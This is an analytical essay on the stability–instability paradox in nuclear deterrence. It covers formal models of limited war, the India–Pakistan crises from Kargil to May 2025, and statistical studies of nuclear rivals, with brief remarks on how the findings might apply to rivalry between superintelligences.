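When catastrophe is very unlikely, the challenger would attack even with little hope of winning, because it expects to lose so little from war. As the risk grows, the challenger becomes easier to deter. Beyond the switching point, the defender's own fear becomes the problem, and it will fight only if it is nearly certain to win. At *n* = 0.02, forces strong enough to make it that certain would also shorten the war and cut the chance of catastrophe from 4.8 to about 0.9 per cent.

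Schram concludes that nuclear risk can replace conventional forces in some disputes but increases the need for them in others. Risk tends to help the defender when both sides value the prize highly, as with West Germany in the Cold War, and to hurt the defender when both value it less, as in many of the superpowers' disputes in Asia, Africa and Latin America. The second result is relevant to limited conflict between superintelligences, since much of what they might contest would be minor compared with their survival. In such disputes, a fall in accident risk could reduce the forces needed for deterrence.

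Escalation risk also affects how long wars last. A defender that fears catastrophe wants to end the war quickly, and may do so by sending either much more force or much less. Near-perfect stability would remove most of this urgency. Powell's model implies that limited wars would become larger as deterrence became more secure, and Schram's implies that they would often become longer. Schram's prediction about the size of the defender's force is less clear when the two sides are nearly evenly matched.

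Schram's main historical example is the Soviet invasion of Hungary in 1956. Moscow sent in 30,000 troops and crushed the revolution in eight days, even though Western governments might have intervened. Asked later why the Americans had stayed out, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev said that "everything happened so quickly that possibly they simply did not have time". This fits the model, but Schram admits that governments have many reasons to end a revolution quickly, so this single case is weak evidence that Moscow hurried because of nuclear risk.

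Which prediction applies to superintelligences depends on what causes accidents. Powell's assumption is better if accidents come from large armies in contact, and Schram's is better if they come from months of fatigue and misread signals. Accidents between superintelligences might instead come from speed, because a war that ends in minutes leaves no time to correct a mistake. Schram does not model this, but he suggests that later work should consider whether rapid decisions raise the risk.

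Two other assumptions in Schram's main model matter more. The first is that only the defender can build up its forces. Schram notes that letting the challenger do so too would sometimes undermine his results, and two superintelligences would surely both prepare. The second is that the players can't bargain. He gets largely the same results from a version with bargaining, but only by adding a commitment problem, in which a shift in power makes a deal unreliable. Without that problem, two fully informed players would settle. So the model supports the claim that lower risk brings more war, but only for rivals that have already failed to find a settlement they can trust.

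### Limited conflict without accidents

Zagare and Kilgour leave accidents out. In their game, a Challenger may demand a change to the status quo. The Defender can concede, respond in kind or escalate. If it responds in kind, the Challenger can stop there or escalate, and the Defender can then escalate too. Limited conflict means that both stay at the lower level. All-out conflict means that both have chosen to escalate.

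Kilgour and Zagare ask two things of a threat. It is credible if the other side believes that its owner would prefer carrying it out to giving way. It is capable if carrying it out would leave the other side worse off than if it had never acted. In these terms, secure second-strike forces give each side a capable and credible threat to answer escalation with escalation. Suppose both have such threats and know each other's preferences. The outcome then depends on the local fight:

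- If the Defender would rather concede than fight locally, the Challenger takes what it wants.
- If the Defender would fight and the Challenger prefers the status quo to a limited conflict, nothing happens.
- If the Defender would fight and the Challenger prefers even a limited conflict to the status quo, they fight and the conflict stays limited.

The last case gives the conditions under which fully informed rivals behave as Snyder's paradox suggests. The Defender's local threat has to be credible but not capable, and its threat to answer escalation has to be both credible and capable. Secure retaliation only limits how far the fighting goes. The Challenger starts it because a local war would hurt it less than living under the status quo. Similarly, in the example built on Schram's model, raising the running cost from 0.04 to 0.25 turned war into peace at the lower escalation risk.

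Mutual fear of all-out war is not enough on its own to upset the status quo. Kilgour and Zagare show that the status quo survives even when both sides would rather back down than carry out their threats. The Challenger expects the Defender to answer a challenge by escalating at once, and knows that it would then have to retreat.

Limited conflict can also begin by mistake. In the 2007 article's numerical example, the Challenger values an unopposed gain at 100, the status quo at 60 and limited conflict at 40. If it expects the Defender either to concede or to respond in kind, it does better to challenge when the chance of a response is below two-thirds. If the Defender does respond, the Challenger learns that the Defender is probably prepared to go further than a local fight. Even a Challenger willing to fight all-out gets only 25 if the Defender matches its escalation, and 45 if the Defender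 gives way. Once it puts the chance of being matched above one-quarter, it does better to keep the conflict limited, which is worth 40.

Kilgour and Zagare see this pattern in Korea in 1950. United Nations forces advanced past the 38th parallel despite Chinese warnings, because their commanders thought China was unlikely to intervene. When it did, the American government scaled back its aims and tried to keep the war limited. This pattern is only one of several that Kilgour and Zagare's assumptions allow, and they do not claim to predict when it will occur.

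More certain retaliation at the highest level of escalation helps to keep such a conflict limited, but it does not correct the misjudgement that started it. Superintelligences that could accurately judge each other's resolve to fight locally would avoid such misjudgements, and would fight only when at least one of them preferred fighting to the status quo.

### Better brakes

In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other and the first to swerve loses. Robert Jervis remarked that players drive faster if they have better brakes, a warning that making each provocation less dangerous may lead to more of them. Barry Nalebuff made a related argument in a 1986 article subtitled "The Neutrality of Escalation". If rivals respond to safer steps by taking more of them, the total risk may stay the same.

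Suppose a state will run a total risk of 10 per cent in order to win. If every step in a crisis carries a 2 per cent chance of all-out war, the state can take five steps. If each step carries a 0.1 per cent chance, it can take 105. At one step a week, the lower risk allows a two-year campaign instead of a five-week crisis, with about the same total risk. Brinkmanship can therefore survive a very low risk per step, provided that the steps are easy to sustain and neither side is in a hurry. No safety device can guarantee near-perfect stability, because that requires the total risk to stay close to zero over the whole rivalry. The rivals would have to refrain from taking more steps as each step became safer.

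Powell reaches a more pessimistic result about missile defence. He expects a defensive system to make the United States press its interests harder in a crisis with a weaker nuclear state. Unless the system is extremely effective, this raises both the risk of a nuclear attack on the United States and the risk that a weapon gets through. The leaders in his argument know what the defences can do, and accept more danger because they have more to gain from standing firm.

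If the risk of accident is exactly zero, repeated steps never add up to any risk. A warship in the strait then blocks passage but creates no risk of accidental escalation, so Schelling's threat no longer works. Jervis's drivers can go as fast as they like because their brakes never fail, and Nalebuff's rivals have no risk to hold constant. Powell's trade-off also disappears, so an attacker can choose how much force to use based on its cost and the threshold for deliberate retaliation.

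Zagare and Kilgour's results do not change, because their model does not include accidents. In Schram's model, setting *n* to zero describes great powers before nuclear weapons, which fought when the prize seemed worth a war. Superintelligences with no accidents to fear would similarly fight over lesser prizes when those seemed worth it, but neither could press a victory far enough to threaten the other's existence.

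## The Kashmir crises since 1998

Scholars of Kashmir disagree about whether a lower risk of escalation increases or reduces limited conflict, a question that also divides the formal models. India and Pakistan have disputed the territory since both became independent in 1947. They fought three wars in the next 25 years, tested nuclear weapons in May 1998, and went through six crises between 1999 and 2025. Writers on the paradox cite this rivalry more often than any other. Their debate about it concerns nuclear states and does not involve AI.

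The Line of Control divides Indian from Pakistani Kashmir. According to Kapur, India would accept it as a permanent border, while Pakistan wants more of the territory. Pakistan also has the weaker armed forces. In the early 2000s India had about twice as many active troops and combat aircraft. Because India kept much of its army far from the border, Pakistan could have matched India's forces for the first few weeks of a war, but it would probably have lost a long one. The state that wanted to change the status quo was therefore the weaker one, whereas NATO had feared an attack by a stronger Soviet army.

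### Kargil, the 2002 stand-off and Mumbai

In February 1999 the two prime ministers met in Lahore and promised to prevent both nuclear and conventional conflict. By May, India had discovered that Pakistani soldiers disguised as local militants were occupying mountain heights near Kargil, up to 12 kilometres inside Indian-held territory. From there they threatened the road that supplies India's forces in Ladakh and India's hold on the Siachen Glacier further north.

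India increased its infantry in the sector from fewer than 10 battalions to more than 50 and attacked uphill with air support, but it ordered its troops and aircraft to stay on its side of the Line of Control. More than 1,000 soldiers from the two sides died, according to Kapur (2008) in *Ten Years of Instability in a Nuclear South Asia*. Pakistan lost ground and found little support abroad. China advised a return to the old positions, and President Clinton told the Pakistani prime minister, Nawaz Sharif, to withdraw his troops. Sharif agreed in July, and the fighting ended that month.

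*Escalation Dynamics Under the Nuclear Shadow* (Sood, 2026) compares all six crises from the viewpoint of a former Indian diplomat. Sood notes that during the Kargil fighting Pakistan's foreign secretary threatened to use "any weapon in our arsenal", and that two days later a spokesman denied this meant nuclear weapons. A former White House official has written that American intelligence detected Pakistani preparations involving nuclear weapons. Pervez Musharraf, then Pakistan's army chief, denied it, and so did India.

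On 13 December 2001, gunmen attacked the Indian parliament and killed several security personnel. India blamed Lashkar-e-Taiba and Jaish-e-Mohammed, two militant groups based in Pakistan. It mobilised about 500,000 troops, and Pakistan mobilised in response. Musharraf, by then president, banned both groups in January 2002. In May, attackers killed more than 30 people at an Indian army camp at Kaluchak, most of them soldiers' relatives. India then planned to send three armoured strike corps into Pakistan's desert to destroy Pakistani forces and seize territory.

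The attack never took place. Richard Armitage, the American deputy secretary of state, got Musharraf to promise to end militant infiltration permanently, and India began to withdraw its troops in October. The two armies had exchanged artillery fire but not fought a battle. Sood nevertheless estimates that India suffered 798 casualties and costs of about $1.5 billion.

In November 2008, ten Lashkar-e-Taiba gunmen landed in Mumbai by boat and attacked several sites over three days, and 174 people died. India captured one gunman and intercepted calls between the attackers and their handlers, which Sood considers credible evidence that Pakistan's intelligence service was involved. India took no military action and relied on foreign pressure instead. Pakistan detained several of the group's leaders, and the crisis eased by the end of December.

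People in Delhi at the time gave Sood two explanations for this restraint, only one of which involved nuclear weapons. Some thought Pakistan's willingness to use nuclear weapons first had deterred India. Others thought India could not hit the group's leaders without killing bystanders, and so preferred to have the United States pressure Pakistan.

### India begins to strike back

On 18 September 2016, four militants killed 19 soldiers at an army camp at Uri in Indian Kashmir. Ten days later, five Indian teams crossed the Line of Control at night, attacked sites where militants were gathering, and returned before dawn without losing anyone. India then told the Pakistani army that the operation was over and announced the raid to the press. Indian media guessed that the raid had killed between 30 and 70 militants. Pakistan said there had been no raid and attributed the deaths of two of its soldiers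 that night to artillery fire. The denial spared it domestic pressure to retaliate, and the crisis ended.

The next crisis began on 14 February 2019, when a suicide bomber drove into a convoy of Indian paramilitary police at Pulwama. Sood puts the dead at 46. Twelve Indian jets then entered Pakistani airspace for about four minutes and bombed what India called a Jaish-e-Mohammed training camp at Balakot, outside Kashmir. India described the camp as a "non-military" target, and Pakistan said the bombs had hit an empty hillside. Pakistani aircraft crossed the Line of Control the next day, and Pakistan captured an Indian pilot who ejected during the air battle that followed.

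Both governments then raised nuclear fears with American officials. Pakistan publicised a meeting of the body that controls its nuclear weapons. Mike Pompeo, the US Secretary of State, later wrote that his staff took a few hours to convince each side that the other was not preparing for nuclear war. Sood suspects some exaggeration but thinks American intervention was critical. Pakistan returned the pilot on 1 March, and both governments claimed success.

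On 22 April 2025, gunmen killed 26 civilians near Pahalgam, a tourist area in Indian Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which called the attack a false-flag operation. On 7 May India used missiles, bombs and drones to strike nine sites, including the headquarters of both militant groups. The strikes lasted 25 minutes. India then told Pakistan that it had avoided military targets and would stop there unless Pakistan escalated.

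Pakistan continued the fighting, and for three nights both sides used drones and missiles while keeping their aircraft in their own airspace. Pakistan claimed to have hit 26 targets in India, and on 10 May India attacked nine Pakistani airfields. A ceasefire began that afternoon. The United States said it had mediated, but India said the two countries had reached the agreement themselves.

There is no agreed death toll for the fighting. India said its opening strikes killed 100 terrorists, while Pakistan said they killed 31 civilians. *Nuclear Opportunism and the Strategic Ceiling* (Park, 2026) puts total casualties "in the dozens".

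### How far the responses reached

| Crisis | India's furthest military action | Limit that India kept |
|---|---|---|
| Kargil, 1999 | Ground and air attacks on its own side of the line | Did not cross the line |
| Stand-off, 2001–02 | Mobilisation along the whole border | Did not attack |
| Mumbai, 2008 | None | Did not use force |
| Uri, 2016 | Ground raids across the line | Stayed inside Kashmir |
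| Balakot, 2019 | Air strike beyond Kashmir | Hit one militant site |
| May 2025 | Missile and drone strikes on much of Pakistan, including airfields | Did not invade |

India's responses have reached further since 2016, but the trend does not go back to 1998. India planned an invasion in 2002 that would have gone well beyond anything it did later, and it used no force in 2008. Pakistan's responses have also escalated, from a denial in 2016 to an air raid in 2019 and several nights of missile and drone attacks in 2025.

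Deaths have not followed the same trend. Kargil remains the deadliest of the six crises because it was the only one in which infantry fought for territory over many weeks. Long-range weapons have let each side strike more of the other's territory in less time, without the losses of a ground war.

Sood describes five levels of possible conflict, from militant attacks to large-scale nuclear war, and places all six crises in the lowest two. Those levels fit the attacks that began the crises, but two states that fire missiles at each other's air bases are fighting a conventional conflict, which is the third level.

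Sood offers political reasons for the change, none of which depend on a shift in the nuclear balance. Narendra Modi's government wanted to look more decisive than its predecessors, and a general election was less than two months away when it ordered the Balakot strike. After the 2025 ceasefire, Modi said India had only paused its operation, would treat future terrorist attacks as acts of war, and would not give in to "nuclear blackmail".

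Both armies had also drawn lessons from 2002, when India mobilised so slowly that Pakistan had time to prepare and the United States had time to intervene. Indian officers developed Cold Start, which Kapur describes as a plan to send three to five division-sized groups 20 to 80 kilometres into Pakistan within four days. The attack would be shallow so that Pakistan would have no reason to respond with a strategic nuclear strike. According to Sood, the Indian government said that it had not adopted the plan. Pakistan nevertheless used it to justify the Nasr, a nuclear-capable missile with a range of 70 kilometres for use against an invading army, which increased the risk of nuclear war that Cold Start was meant to reduce.

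### Kapur's argument

If both sides were sure that a conventional war would stay conventional, India could answer a Pakistani raid by invading, and Pakistan would expect this. Kapur concludes that a very stable nuclear balance should have made Pakistan cautious. Instead, Pakistan became bolder as its nuclear capability grew. It began to support the insurgency in Indian Kashmir in the late 1980s, when it could probably have assembled a weapon at short notice, and it sent its own troops across the Line of Control within a year of the 1998 tests.

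Kapur explains this by separating two steps of escalation, and concludes that instability encouraged Pakistan's attacks. Pakistan could risk a raid because it was unlikely to turn nuclear at once, while India hesitated to reply with a full-scale invasion because that might well turn nuclear. The danger also brought in foreign governments, which Pakistan hoped would press India to negotiate over Kashmir.

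Much of Kapur's evidence comes from interviews. Benazir Bhutto, a former prime minister of Pakistan, told him that senior officers believed India "could not resort to conventional war" because Pakistan had a nuclear deterrent. The army had shown her a plan like the Kargil operation in 1989 and 1996, and she said she had rejected it. Jalil Jilani, a Pakistani foreign ministry official, said the chance of a conflict getting "out of hand" had deterred India and given the rest of the world a stake in peace.

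These statements fit Kapur's explanation closely, but they date from 2004. Bhutto was not in office when the army went ahead with the operation in 1999, so she could describe only what officers had argued in earlier years.

Indian leaders' recollections are harder to reconcile with the paradox. When Kapur asked former Indian leaders why they had not crossed the Line of Control during the Kargil war, they gave mainly non-nuclear reasons. V. P. Malik, who had commanded the army, said that the government wanted international support and that India was winning without crossing. He said India would have crossed despite Pakistan's nuclear weapons if the fighting had gone badly, but he conceded that those weapons had led India to rule out a full-scale war.

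Kapur accepts this account in his 2008 article. The account is compatible with his earlier argument, which requires only that a full-scale war be too dangerous for India. But it means that Pakistan's nuclear weapons protected it from less than its planners may have thought. The weapons protected Pakistan from an invasion meant to defeat the country, but not from an attack across the Line of Control at Kargil.

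Officials' recollections may be unreliable on this point. Brajesh Mishra, India's national security adviser during both crises, told Kapur that fear of nuclear weapons would not have stopped the cabinet from approving a crossing of the Line of Control at Kargil. But Sood quotes Mishra as saying of the 2002 crisis that if India crossed the Line "there is bound to be an all-out war". Mishra may have judged the two situations differently or changed his mind about the danger.

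### Replies to Kapur

Sumit Ganguly has argued that Kargil "conformed closely" to the paradox. In a book on the crises, he and Devin Hagerty argue that both governments had strong reasons to attack each other and held back because they feared nuclear war. They also think Pakistan probably would not have gone into Kargil without nuclear weapons. Kapur agrees with them about Kargil's origins, but he attributes the lack of escalation in the crises mainly to India's concern for world opinion, its belief that its threats against Pakistan were working, and the military losses it would have suffered by attacking a prepared enemy.

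The disagreement over whether Kargil fits the paradox is therefore partly about terminology. Ganguly uses "stability–instability paradox" to include violence that fear of escalation makes possible, and Kapur does not, but they describe similar mechanisms.

Scholars disagree about whether nuclear weapons have made the region safer. Krepon quotes Hagerty, who in 1998 called it an "ironclad law" that nuclear states do not fight wars with one another. The Kargil conflict broke out the following year and was a war by the usual threshold of 1,000 battle deaths. Hagerty had acknowledged that nuclear weapons do not deter guerrilla operations, but the infiltrators at Kargil were soldiers posing as guerrillas.

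Krepon divides the paradox into two claims, that nuclear weapons increase tension between rivals and that they prevent a major war. In 2004 he thought the first was already amply proven in South Asia. He was less sure that the second would continue to hold there, because neither India nor Pakistan yet had a fully assured second-strike capability. He also suggested that the early years of a nuclear rivalry are the most dangerous, since each side knows little about the other's forces and communication is poor. Inexperience does not seem to explain all of the violence, because in 2025, 27 years after their tests, the two states exchanged strikes over a wider area than in any earlier crisis since 1998.

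Kapur's contrast with Cold War Europe is also open to question. Some analysts came to believe that Soviet armies were not much stronger than NATO's. If they were right, Europe was not a clear case of nuclear risk holding back a strong challenger. And when the Soviet Union sent missiles to Cuba in 1962, it challenged the United States in a region where the United States was much stronger, somewhat as Pakistan later challenged India.

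The Kashmir crises may also resemble the Cuban missile crisis in their aftermath. One view is that secure nuclear weapons tempt leaders to take risks until a crisis makes nuclear war seem imminent, and that fear then makes them more careful. Khrushchev became more moderate after Cuba, and Musharraf may have done so after 2002. Krepon sees a similar pattern in diplomacy. The superpowers set up a hotline and agreed to ban nuclear tests in the atmosphere within a year of the Cuban crisis, and India and Pakistan held talks on nuclear safety measures in 2004.

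Musharraf's change of course may have had causes other than fear. Kapur attributes it mainly to the attacks of 11 September 2001, after which the United States demanded that Pakistan act against militants, and to the militants' attempts to kill Musharraf. If fear did make him cautious, that caution may have been his alone. He resigned in August 2008, and the Mumbai attack followed three months later.

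Statements about the Kargil war fit both the red-line and the brinkmanship explanations that Christopher Watterson distinguished. The Pakistani analyst Shireen Mazari told Kapur that under nuclear deterrence each side knows it "cannot cross a particular threshold", so limited war in Kashmir becomes possible. Krepon reports that the committee that reviewed the war for the Indian government similarly thought that the 1998 tests had left room for conventional war up to a threshold, and that Pakistan had exploited that room. Both of these views fit the red-line explanation, whereas Jilani's remark about conflicts getting out of hand fits brinkmanship.

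A planner could have believed both that occupying the heights would not set off a nuclear war and that fear of a larger war would stop India from retaking them. Pakistan's plan to take and keep the heights depended on both beliefs. As in the earlier example of the empty valley, Pakistan took the heights without a battle and left India to start one, but the plan failed because India was willing to fight.

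### Why India hits back

Park considers the fighting of May 2025 a clear case of the paradox. He argues that both sides felt free to use conventional force because they were certain that nuclear weapons would prevent a full-scale invasion. But he also says that shared "nuclear anxiety" made them accept mediation quickly. Governments that were certain the fighting would stay limited would have had little to be anxious about. Park infers their certainty mainly from how carefully they chose their targets, but frightened governments would also choose targets carefully.

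Park may still be right about India, because much of his argument is about why India retaliates, while Kapur's is about why Pakistan and the militants it backs attack. The brinkmanship explanation could fit the weaker state and the red-line explanation the stronger one. Kapur's own reasoning suggests that the red-line explanation fits India, because a lower risk of escalation should make India more willing to hit back. Malik told Kapur that "Kargil showed the way" and that if Pakistan could fight a limited war without setting off a nuclear one, India could too.

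### What near-perfect stability would change

If Kapur is right, near-perfect stability would take away much of the weaker side's protection and might reduce this kind of aggression. Militants attacked again at Pulwama and Pahalgam after India began its strikes in 2016, and Sood admits that India cannot claim to have changed Pakistan's strategic behaviour. This may seem to count against Kapur's argument, but limited retaliation might fail where the threat of a larger attack would succeed, as a simple example shows.

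Suppose A, the weaker state, gains 2 from a raid on B. B can ignore the raid, carry out a small reprisal in which A loses 1, or launch an offensive in which A loses 20. If all-out war doesn't follow, the reprisal is worth 1 to B and the offensive is worth 4, because the offensive would end the raids. All-out war is worth −100 to each side, and the offensive is ten times as likely as the reprisal to cause it. For simplicity, the raid itself carries no risk of war.

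| Risk of all-out war (offensive / reprisal) | B's best response | A's payoff from raiding | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% / 2% | Ignore the raid | 2 | A raids |
| 5% / 0.5% | Reprisal | About 0.5 | A raids and B hits back |
| 0 / 0 | Offensive | −18 | A stays at home |

As the risk falls, violence first increases and then stops. In the middle row, B is confident enough to hit back, but not to do anything that would leave A worse off for raiding. In this example, B prefers the offensive once the offensive's risk of causing all-out war drops below about 3 per cent. India and Pakistan may have moved from the first row to the second between 2008 and 2016. If so, the paradox describes the change so far, and Kapur's argument describes what would happen if the risk fell much further.

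The last row assumes that B can hurt A badly without threatening A's existence. Near-perfect stability would remove the danger of accidental escalation, but A could still choose to retaliate with everything it had if it faced destruction. In early 2002 Khalid Kidwai, the general in charge of Pakistan's nuclear forces, said that Pakistan would use nuclear weapons only if its "very existence" was at stake. Pakistan is a narrow country with important cities and roads near the border, so India might not be able to mount an offensive that was both painful and clearly limited. In that case, Pakistan's nuclear weapons would still give it some protection, however small the risk of accidental escalation became.

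The same would apply to two superintelligences of unequal strength. The stronger one could deter raids if it had a severe punishment that left the weaker one's survival and second-strike capability intact. Without such a punishment, the weaker one could go on raiding. The punishment would deter only if the victim could identify the attacker, which Pakistan's denials at Kargil and after Pahalgam were meant to prevent.

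Kapur's argument is not reassuring when the dissatisfied rival is the stronger one, as NATO believed the Soviet Union to be, because removing the nuclear risk would free that rival to attack.

### Evidence that could settle the dispute

The two explanations predict opposite responses by Pakistan to a change in escalation risk. If Pakistan attacks because it trusts that fighting will stay limited, it should attack less when a full-scale war becomes more likely to turn nuclear. If it attacks because India fears such a war, it should attack more, at least until the danger is so great that even a raid seems reckless. A historian could compare attacks before and after Pakistan deployed the Nasr missile, which raised the risk, but India's government and weapons and Pakistan's relations with the militants also changed during those years.

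Falling violence after 2002 raises the same difficulty. The Indian government counted 4,522 militant incidents in Jammu and Kashmir in 2001 and 1,667 in 2006. Kapur noted in 2005 that Pakistan had become more restrained as Indian leaders grew more confident that they could fight a limited war safely, which is what his argument predicts. He did not claim that this confidence had caused the change, and in his 2008 article he attributed it mostly to American pressure.

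Pakistan's choice of weapons also leaves its motives unclear. Its development of the Nasr, a nuclear missile for battlefield use, suggests that it sees some risk of escalation as useful, since a state that wanted fighting to stay safely limited would have little reason to build one. However, NATO put similar weapons in Europe purely to deter an invasion. Pakistan may want the risk for the same reason, as cover while it supports attacks, or for both.

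Nuclear signals during the crises are ambiguous too. Pakistan drew attention to its nuclear forces in 2002 and 2019, which is consistent with brinkmanship, but hardly did so in 2008 or 2016. Sood found almost no nuclear threats from either side in the 2025 crisis. One exception was a report that Pakistan had scheduled a meeting of its nuclear command body. The report helped draw in the United States before Pakistan's defence minister denied that any meeting had taken place. In most of the crises, such signals came after India had mobilised or struck, so they show how Pakistan tried to limit India's response but not why the original attack occurred.

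Records made before an attack would be more useful than any of this. For Kargil, the most useful would be the Pakistani army's estimate of what India would do if it could not retake the heights. If the planners expected India to accept the loss because a wider war might turn nuclear, that would support Kapur. If they expected India to fight back locally and thought even a wider war would stay conventional, they were relying on stability, and Kapur would be wrong about the case his argument depends on most.

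## Evidence from other nuclear rivals

Scholars may have studied Kashmir so much because it seems to fit the paradox. Bailo and Goldsmith (2021) raise this objection in *No paradox here?* against most case studies of the paradox, which cover either India and Pakistan or the two superpowers. Statistical studies reduce this selection bias by comparing many pairs of states. All the evidence below is about nuclear states, not AI.

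### Pairs with and without nuclear weapons

*Evaluating the Nuclear Peace Hypothesis* (Rauchhaus, 2009) compared pairs of states around the world. When both states had nuclear weapons, war between them was much less likely, but they seemed to take more risks in minor disputes. Rauchhaus concluded that the evidence supports the paradox.

In *Questioning the Effect of Nuclear Weapons on Conflict* (2015), Mark Bell and Nicholas Miller report that pairs of nuclear states are not significantly less likely than other pairs to fight wars, and are neither more nor less aggressive at low levels of conflict. Earlier work had implied that such pairs were about 2.7 million times less likely to go to war. Estimates like that can arise when the data contain hardly any wars between nuclear states. If there were none, the estimated odds of war between nuclear states would be zero, and other pairs that had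 fought would appear infinitely more likely to go to war.

Bell and Miller also accounted for whether a pair had fought before. Suppose two rivals clash in three years out of ten, both before and after they acquire nuclear weapons, while most other pairs of states never clash. Comparing the rivals with those other pairs would make the weapons look dangerous even though they had changed nothing. But Bell and Miller's result does not prove that nuclear weapons have no effect, because with so few nuclear pairs a study could easily miss a real effect.

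Bailo and Goldsmith's data show how few nuclear rivals there are. The data cover 167 countries from 1954 to 2010 and give each pair a yearly conflict score from 0 to 6. Pairs without nuclear weapons average 0.01, and the 44 pairs in which both states had them average 0.25. But 25 of those 44 had no conflict at all, and the five most hostile account for about 85 per cent of the group's total score, with India and Pakistan alone contributing over a quarter. The average for pairs without nuclear weapons is also a poor benchmark, because it mostly reflects pairs such as Tanzania and Turkey, which have little to fight about.

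Other studies cover rivalries in which only one side has nuclear weapons. Beardsley and Asal (2009) examined international crises from 1945 to 2000 in *Nuclear Weapons as Shields* and found that opponents of nuclear states were more reluctant to use violence, but that nuclear weapons had little effect on how often crises occurred. Bell and Miller found more low-level conflict in pairs with one nuclear state. A later reanalysis, *Does the Bomb Really Embolden*, found this emboldening effect less robust than its proponents had claimed. The dispute matters little for Snyder's argument, which applies only when both sides can retaliate.

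### Artificial comparisons

Bailo and Goldsmith estimated how much two rivals would have fought if they had not both acquired nuclear weapons. For each rivalry, they built an artificial comparison pair from between 17 and 27 other pairs of countries with a similar history of conflict. They weighted these pairs so that the combination matched the rivals as closely as possible up to the year when both had nuclear weapons. They then used the combination's level of conflict after that year to estimate how much the rivals would have fought without the weapons.

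| Rivals, and year both had nuclear weapons | Largest parts of the artificial pair | Rivals' later conflict compared with it |
|---|---|---|
| India and Pakistan, 1990 | Egypt–Israel 57%, Greece–Turkey 32% | Much higher |
| China and India, 1988 | Nicaragua–Costa Rica 53%, Greece–Turkey 35% | About the same |
| North Korea and the United States, 2006 | Israel–Saudi Arabia 35%, Greece–Turkey 29% | Lower |

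Only India and Pakistan behaved as the paradox predicts, and even that result is open to doubt because the artificial pair they were compared with is more than half Egypt and Israel. Egypt and Israel signed a peace treaty in 1979, whereas India and Pakistan never settled their dispute over Kashmir. The artificial pair may therefore be too peaceful to show what India and Pakistan would have done in the 1990s.

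The other two results are weak evidence against the paradox. China and India largely resolved a border confrontation in 1988, the same year that Bailo and Goldsmith count India as a nuclear state. Based on their reading of Powell's model, Bailo and Goldsmith had expected no increase in conflict, because neither country cared enough about the border to run large risks for it. Their data also end before the tensions of 2017 and 2020. For North Korea, they had only four years of data after 2006, and they acknowledge that it did not convincingly show it could put a nuclear warhead on a missile until 2013.

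The United States therefore had little reason to fear a nuclear attack on its own territory during those four years, so Snyder's condition did not hold. It hardly held for India and Pakistan in 1990 either. These comparisons test what happens when a second rival acquires its first few weapons, whereas Snyder's claim and the question about superintelligences both concern what happens as retaliation becomes more certain.

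### A direct measure of stability

A 2015 draft by Matthew Kroenig and Trager, which has no known published version, comes much closer to Snyder's claim. They compare nuclear pairs only with one another, using 624 pair-years between 1950 and 1992, where a pair-year is one pair of states in one year. They call a pair stable if each state could reliably deliver nuclear weapons to the other's homeland. Militarised disputes include threats and shows of force as well as wars. Stable pairs had a dispute in 32 of 306 pair-years (10 per cent), compared with 14 of 318 (4 per cent) for unstable pairs.

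After adjusting for trade, distance, democracy and the balance of national power, they estimate that stability raises the chance of a dispute by about 950 per cent. For an otherwise average pair, the chance rises from about 0.05 to 0.5 per cent a year. These estimates are very uncertain. Both 95 per cent confidence intervals start near zero, and they extend to 3.4 per cent for stable pairs and 0.4 per cent for unstable ones.

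States may build secure forces because they expect trouble, so hostility may cause stability rather than the reverse. When Kroenig and Trager adjusted for how likely each pair was to become stable, the estimated increase fell to roughly 400 per cent. They also report that the effect remains when they leave out the superpowers and India and Pakistan. But they list 624 pair-years for this test too, which can't be right if they removed any pairs.

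Their definition of stability is a bigger problem, because a state that can reach an enemy may not be able to retaliate after an attack. Wohlstetter's ten obsolete bombers would pass their test if they had the range. Kroenig and Trager date the Soviet ability to reach the United States to 1956, so the Berlin and Cuban crises that followed fall in years they count as stable. Yet Tyler Bowen, in *Threading the Needle*, rates the Soviet second-strike capability at the time as weak and reports that the Soviet Union had only four operational launch sites for intercontinental missiles in 1961. Kroenig and Trager also tried a stricter measure, which counts a pair as unstable if one side has at least 75 per cent of the warheads. The coefficient for stability was then about half as large, though still statistically significant.

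They also graded stability from 0 to 5 by the number of warheads and delivery systems on both sides, and disputes were more common at higher grades. This is the most direct evidence that conflict increases with the degree of stability. But the top two grades require each side to have at least 1,000 warheads. Only the United States and the Soviet Union had that many, so those grades cover only that rivalry over time.

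### The Cold War

The superpowers had their worst confrontations early, over Berlin between 1958 and 1961 and over Cuba in 1962. By the end of the 1960s both had large protected forces, and Europe had no further crisis on that scale. Bailo and Goldsmith's longer series shows a similar pattern. Conflict between the superpowers rose immediately after 1945, when only the United States had nuclear weapons. It did not clearly jump again once the Soviet Union had them, and it eventually declined. If secure deterrence encouraged direct conflict, the superpowers should have clashed more as their forces became safer.

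The superpowers backed opposite sides in wars elsewhere, but they started doing so before deterrence was secure. The Korean War broke out in 1950, less than a year after the first Soviet nuclear test and six years before the Soviet Union could reach the United States with nuclear weapons, according to Kroenig and Trager. Ordinary rivalry is enough to explain why both got involved. Later wars in Vietnam, Angola and Afghanistan are more consistent with the paradox, but they also followed the collapse of colonial empires and local struggles for power. To attribute these wars to the paradox, a historian would have to show that Washington or Moscow would have stayed out if its own nuclear forces had been vulnerable.

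Nuclear weapons better explain why these wars did not spread to the superpowers. Park makes a similar argument about the war in Ukraine, which has no nuclear weapons but has nuclear-armed backers. He thinks the nuclear balance between Russia and those backers creates a "strategic ceiling" that prevents a global war but permits a long and brutal local one. Such a ceiling may well exist, but it does not explain why the war began.

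Morris, in a US Army monograph, counts only two direct wars between nuclear states: the Sino-Soviet border war of 1969 and the Kargil war of 1999. According to Kroenig and Trager, China could not reliably deliver a nuclear weapon to Moscow until 1975, so the nuclear threat in 1969 was one-sided. India and Pakistan had an estimated eight warheads each in 1999. Neither war involved two large and well-protected nuclear forces. Two wars are too few to establish a general rule, but they don't suggest that rivals with the most secure nuclear forces are the most likely to fight.

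### Berlin, Cuba and the uses of limited force

The paradox is usually a claim about how often states challenge each other, but Bowen studies how often their challenges succeed. He found 13 demands, from the Berlin crisis of 1958 to the war in Ukraine, that one nuclear state made of another and backed with the threat of a limited conventional victory. He counts five as successful.

Bowen argues that a challenger needs two things to succeed. One is a conventional operation that can achieve its aim within limits on where it fights, what it attacks, how many forces it uses or how long the fighting lasts. The other is a strong second-strike capability, so that the target cannot credibly threaten to answer a local defeat with nuclear weapons. The target must then give way or escalate.

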